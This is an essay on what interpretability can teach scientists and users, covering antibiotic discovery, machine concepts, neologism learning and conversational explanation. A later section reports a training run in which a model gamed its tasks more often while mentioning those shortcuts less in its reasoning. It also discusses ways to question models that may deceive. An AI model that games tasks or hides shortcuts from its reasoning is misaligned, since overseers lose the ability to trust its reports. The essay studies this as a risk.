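Researchers took this step in the search for antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict the effects of about 12 million more compounds. They then used an explanation method to identify which part of a promising molecule accounted for its high score. They grouped molecules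 that shared such a part, tested 283 compounds, and found one class that worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including in infected mice.

The result in mice confirms a discovery about the compounds. The explanations pointed to a shared structure, which chemists can use to design new molecules without running the networks again. The study doesn't show how much longer the search would have taken with the predictions alone. It also doesn't show that the shared structure fully accounts for the networks' predictions, but that matters less when the drug itself can be tested.

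Most claims about biology models are at an earlier stage. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports that the company's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model of genomes made by the Arc Institute. This is a good check that the model and the method detect real biological structure, because biologists already know much of the tree. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, also hopes to find biological principles that nobody knows yet, and says they could lead to breakthroughs. It is still a hypothesis that the model contains such principles.

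A hypothesis like this can easily be wrong. The asthma rule, for example, would have misled a scientist who took it at face value. Interpretability can suggest experiments, and its value to science depends on whether those experiments succeed more often than the ones scientists would have tried anyway.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines need new words for the concepts they don't share, because familiar words can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, found a unit in a network that tracked whether a review was positive and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would call the concept sentimentₘ, with the *m* for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. The two very different vectors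 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for "chair" suggest this caution is justified.

A good new word also has a useful level of detail. "Doomscrolling" leaves out which phone someone is holding but is much more specific than "activity". A complete account of a network's calculations is too detailed for conversation, and a description of its outputs alone leaves out too much.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though people may be able to describe any new idea with a longer phrase, because long phrases are hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, it would be difficult to talk about a houseboat. This is a good argument for naming a concept once people have understood it, but it doesn't show that a name helps them understand it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without knowing what it is, and they recommend choosing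 concepts just beyond what the learner already knows.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of giving a language model a new word. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma 3, a small model from Google, and used the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". For each request, they supplied one answer with the intended quality, such as being only one sentence long, and one ordinary answer. They then trained only the new word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the model favoured the first kind of answer.

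They then asked the model what the new word meant. It had never seen a definition, but it often produced a sensible one. To check these descriptions, the researchers replaced the invented word with the model's description of it and measured how much of the effect remained:

share of the gap closed = (new score − ordinary score) / (training examples' score − ordinary score)

| Quality the word stood for | Invented word | Model's description | Best single-word synonym |
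|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to believe the model. It caught a poor description in the fourth row, where the model used "like" constantly when given the invented word but couldn't explain that the word meant this.

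The test also revealed descriptions that work only on machines. When the researchers asked for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose typical answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would not guess that "lack" means "be brief", so a description can pass this test without teaching a person anything.

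So far, the method has mainly taught machines words for human ideas, such as flattery. One invented word came closer to a machine concept, since it stood for answers to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. These experiments measured models' behaviour and did not test whether people learned anything. An experiment like the AlphaZero study could test this by giving some people a new word with examples and others only the examples, then asking both groups to recognise the concept in new cases.

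### A model that teaches by conversation

Kim and colleagues propose that models explain themselves in conversation instead of giving everyone the same explanation. Like a good teacher, the model would notice what a person has misunderstood. It would also take the initiative, for instance by clarifying things the person hasn't asked about, and the person would come to understand better how the model works. The proposal has support from Nanda, a coauthor who also works on detecting deception.

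They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's chess knowledge. The model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, invent a name for a new concept, and set puzzles that get gradually harder. The player could ask why a different move fails, which the grandmasters in the original study couldn't do. In another example, a model trained on the whole history of a research project suggests to its developers what they have overlooked. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment.

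Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation covers only what the person and the model happen to discuss, so it is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a mechanism and may miss important behaviour. It also leaves no single explanation that other people can inspect, though the model could write a summary at the end. They recommend examining a model's internals directly if it might be deceptive.

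Such a method is hard to test because the learner's replies shape the explanation. Two people who start with the same question may have very different conversations, and neither can be repeated exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether people can predict how the model would classify new examples, or whether they get better at a task such as chess. A prediction test is more useful here than it is for a loan officer, because the aim is to learn the model's own concept. Researchers could also assign people at random to a conversation, a fixed explanation or examples alone, and compare the groups' average results. Education researchers run trials like this on lessons with human teachers, which also vary.

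To save time, Kim and colleagues also propose using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing a method. The story of "lack" is a reason for caution. A language model might share the teacher's odd associations and so perfectly follow an explanation that would make no sense to a human student.

### Whether a model's account of itself is reliable

A teacher has to know the subject, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models don't know why they behave as they do. They compare this to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state its rules. They propose that the person and the model investigate together, with the person suggesting cases and the model reporting what it would do. This could work if the reports are accurate, and researchers can check some of them by running the model on those cases.

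Training can also make a model's account less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to stop the model from gaming its tasks, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the work. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

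In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning was probably the cause. It was a small run and not part of any product, and Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Still, it shows that a model can start leaving out the most important part of an account without anyone intending it.

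Explanations for users may be under more pressure of this kind than the reasoning in that run, which was not an explanation for a user, because companies train what a model says to people partly on whether people like it. A model rewarded for satisfying its users could learn to give pleasing explanations, whether or not they are accurate. The Google result doesn't test this, but it is a reason to measure what learners can do rather than how satisfied they are.

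People aren't good at noticing the problem. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence helped people judge the answers better. The experiment measured confidence in single answers, but a student who trusts an explanation because it is long could also learn something false from it.

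Kim and colleagues suggest that conversation might help even with a model that intends to deceive. Researchers could question the model while changing its activations, and look for answers that contradict what its internals show. Neurosurgeons similarly talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. The idea is worth testing, but a contradiction would be hard to interpret because changing activations can itself damage a model's answers. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, a tool meant to make models more honest led one model to report faults it didn't have.

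How much it matters whether an explanation reflects how a model works depends on what a person is trying to learn. A chess player can try an idea from a model and see whether it wins games, even if the model's stated reason for it was invented. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model produced it. Someone who wants to learn about the model itself can't rely on checks like these. If a model's explanation is that it ignores an applicant's postcode, for example, they can test this by changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes.
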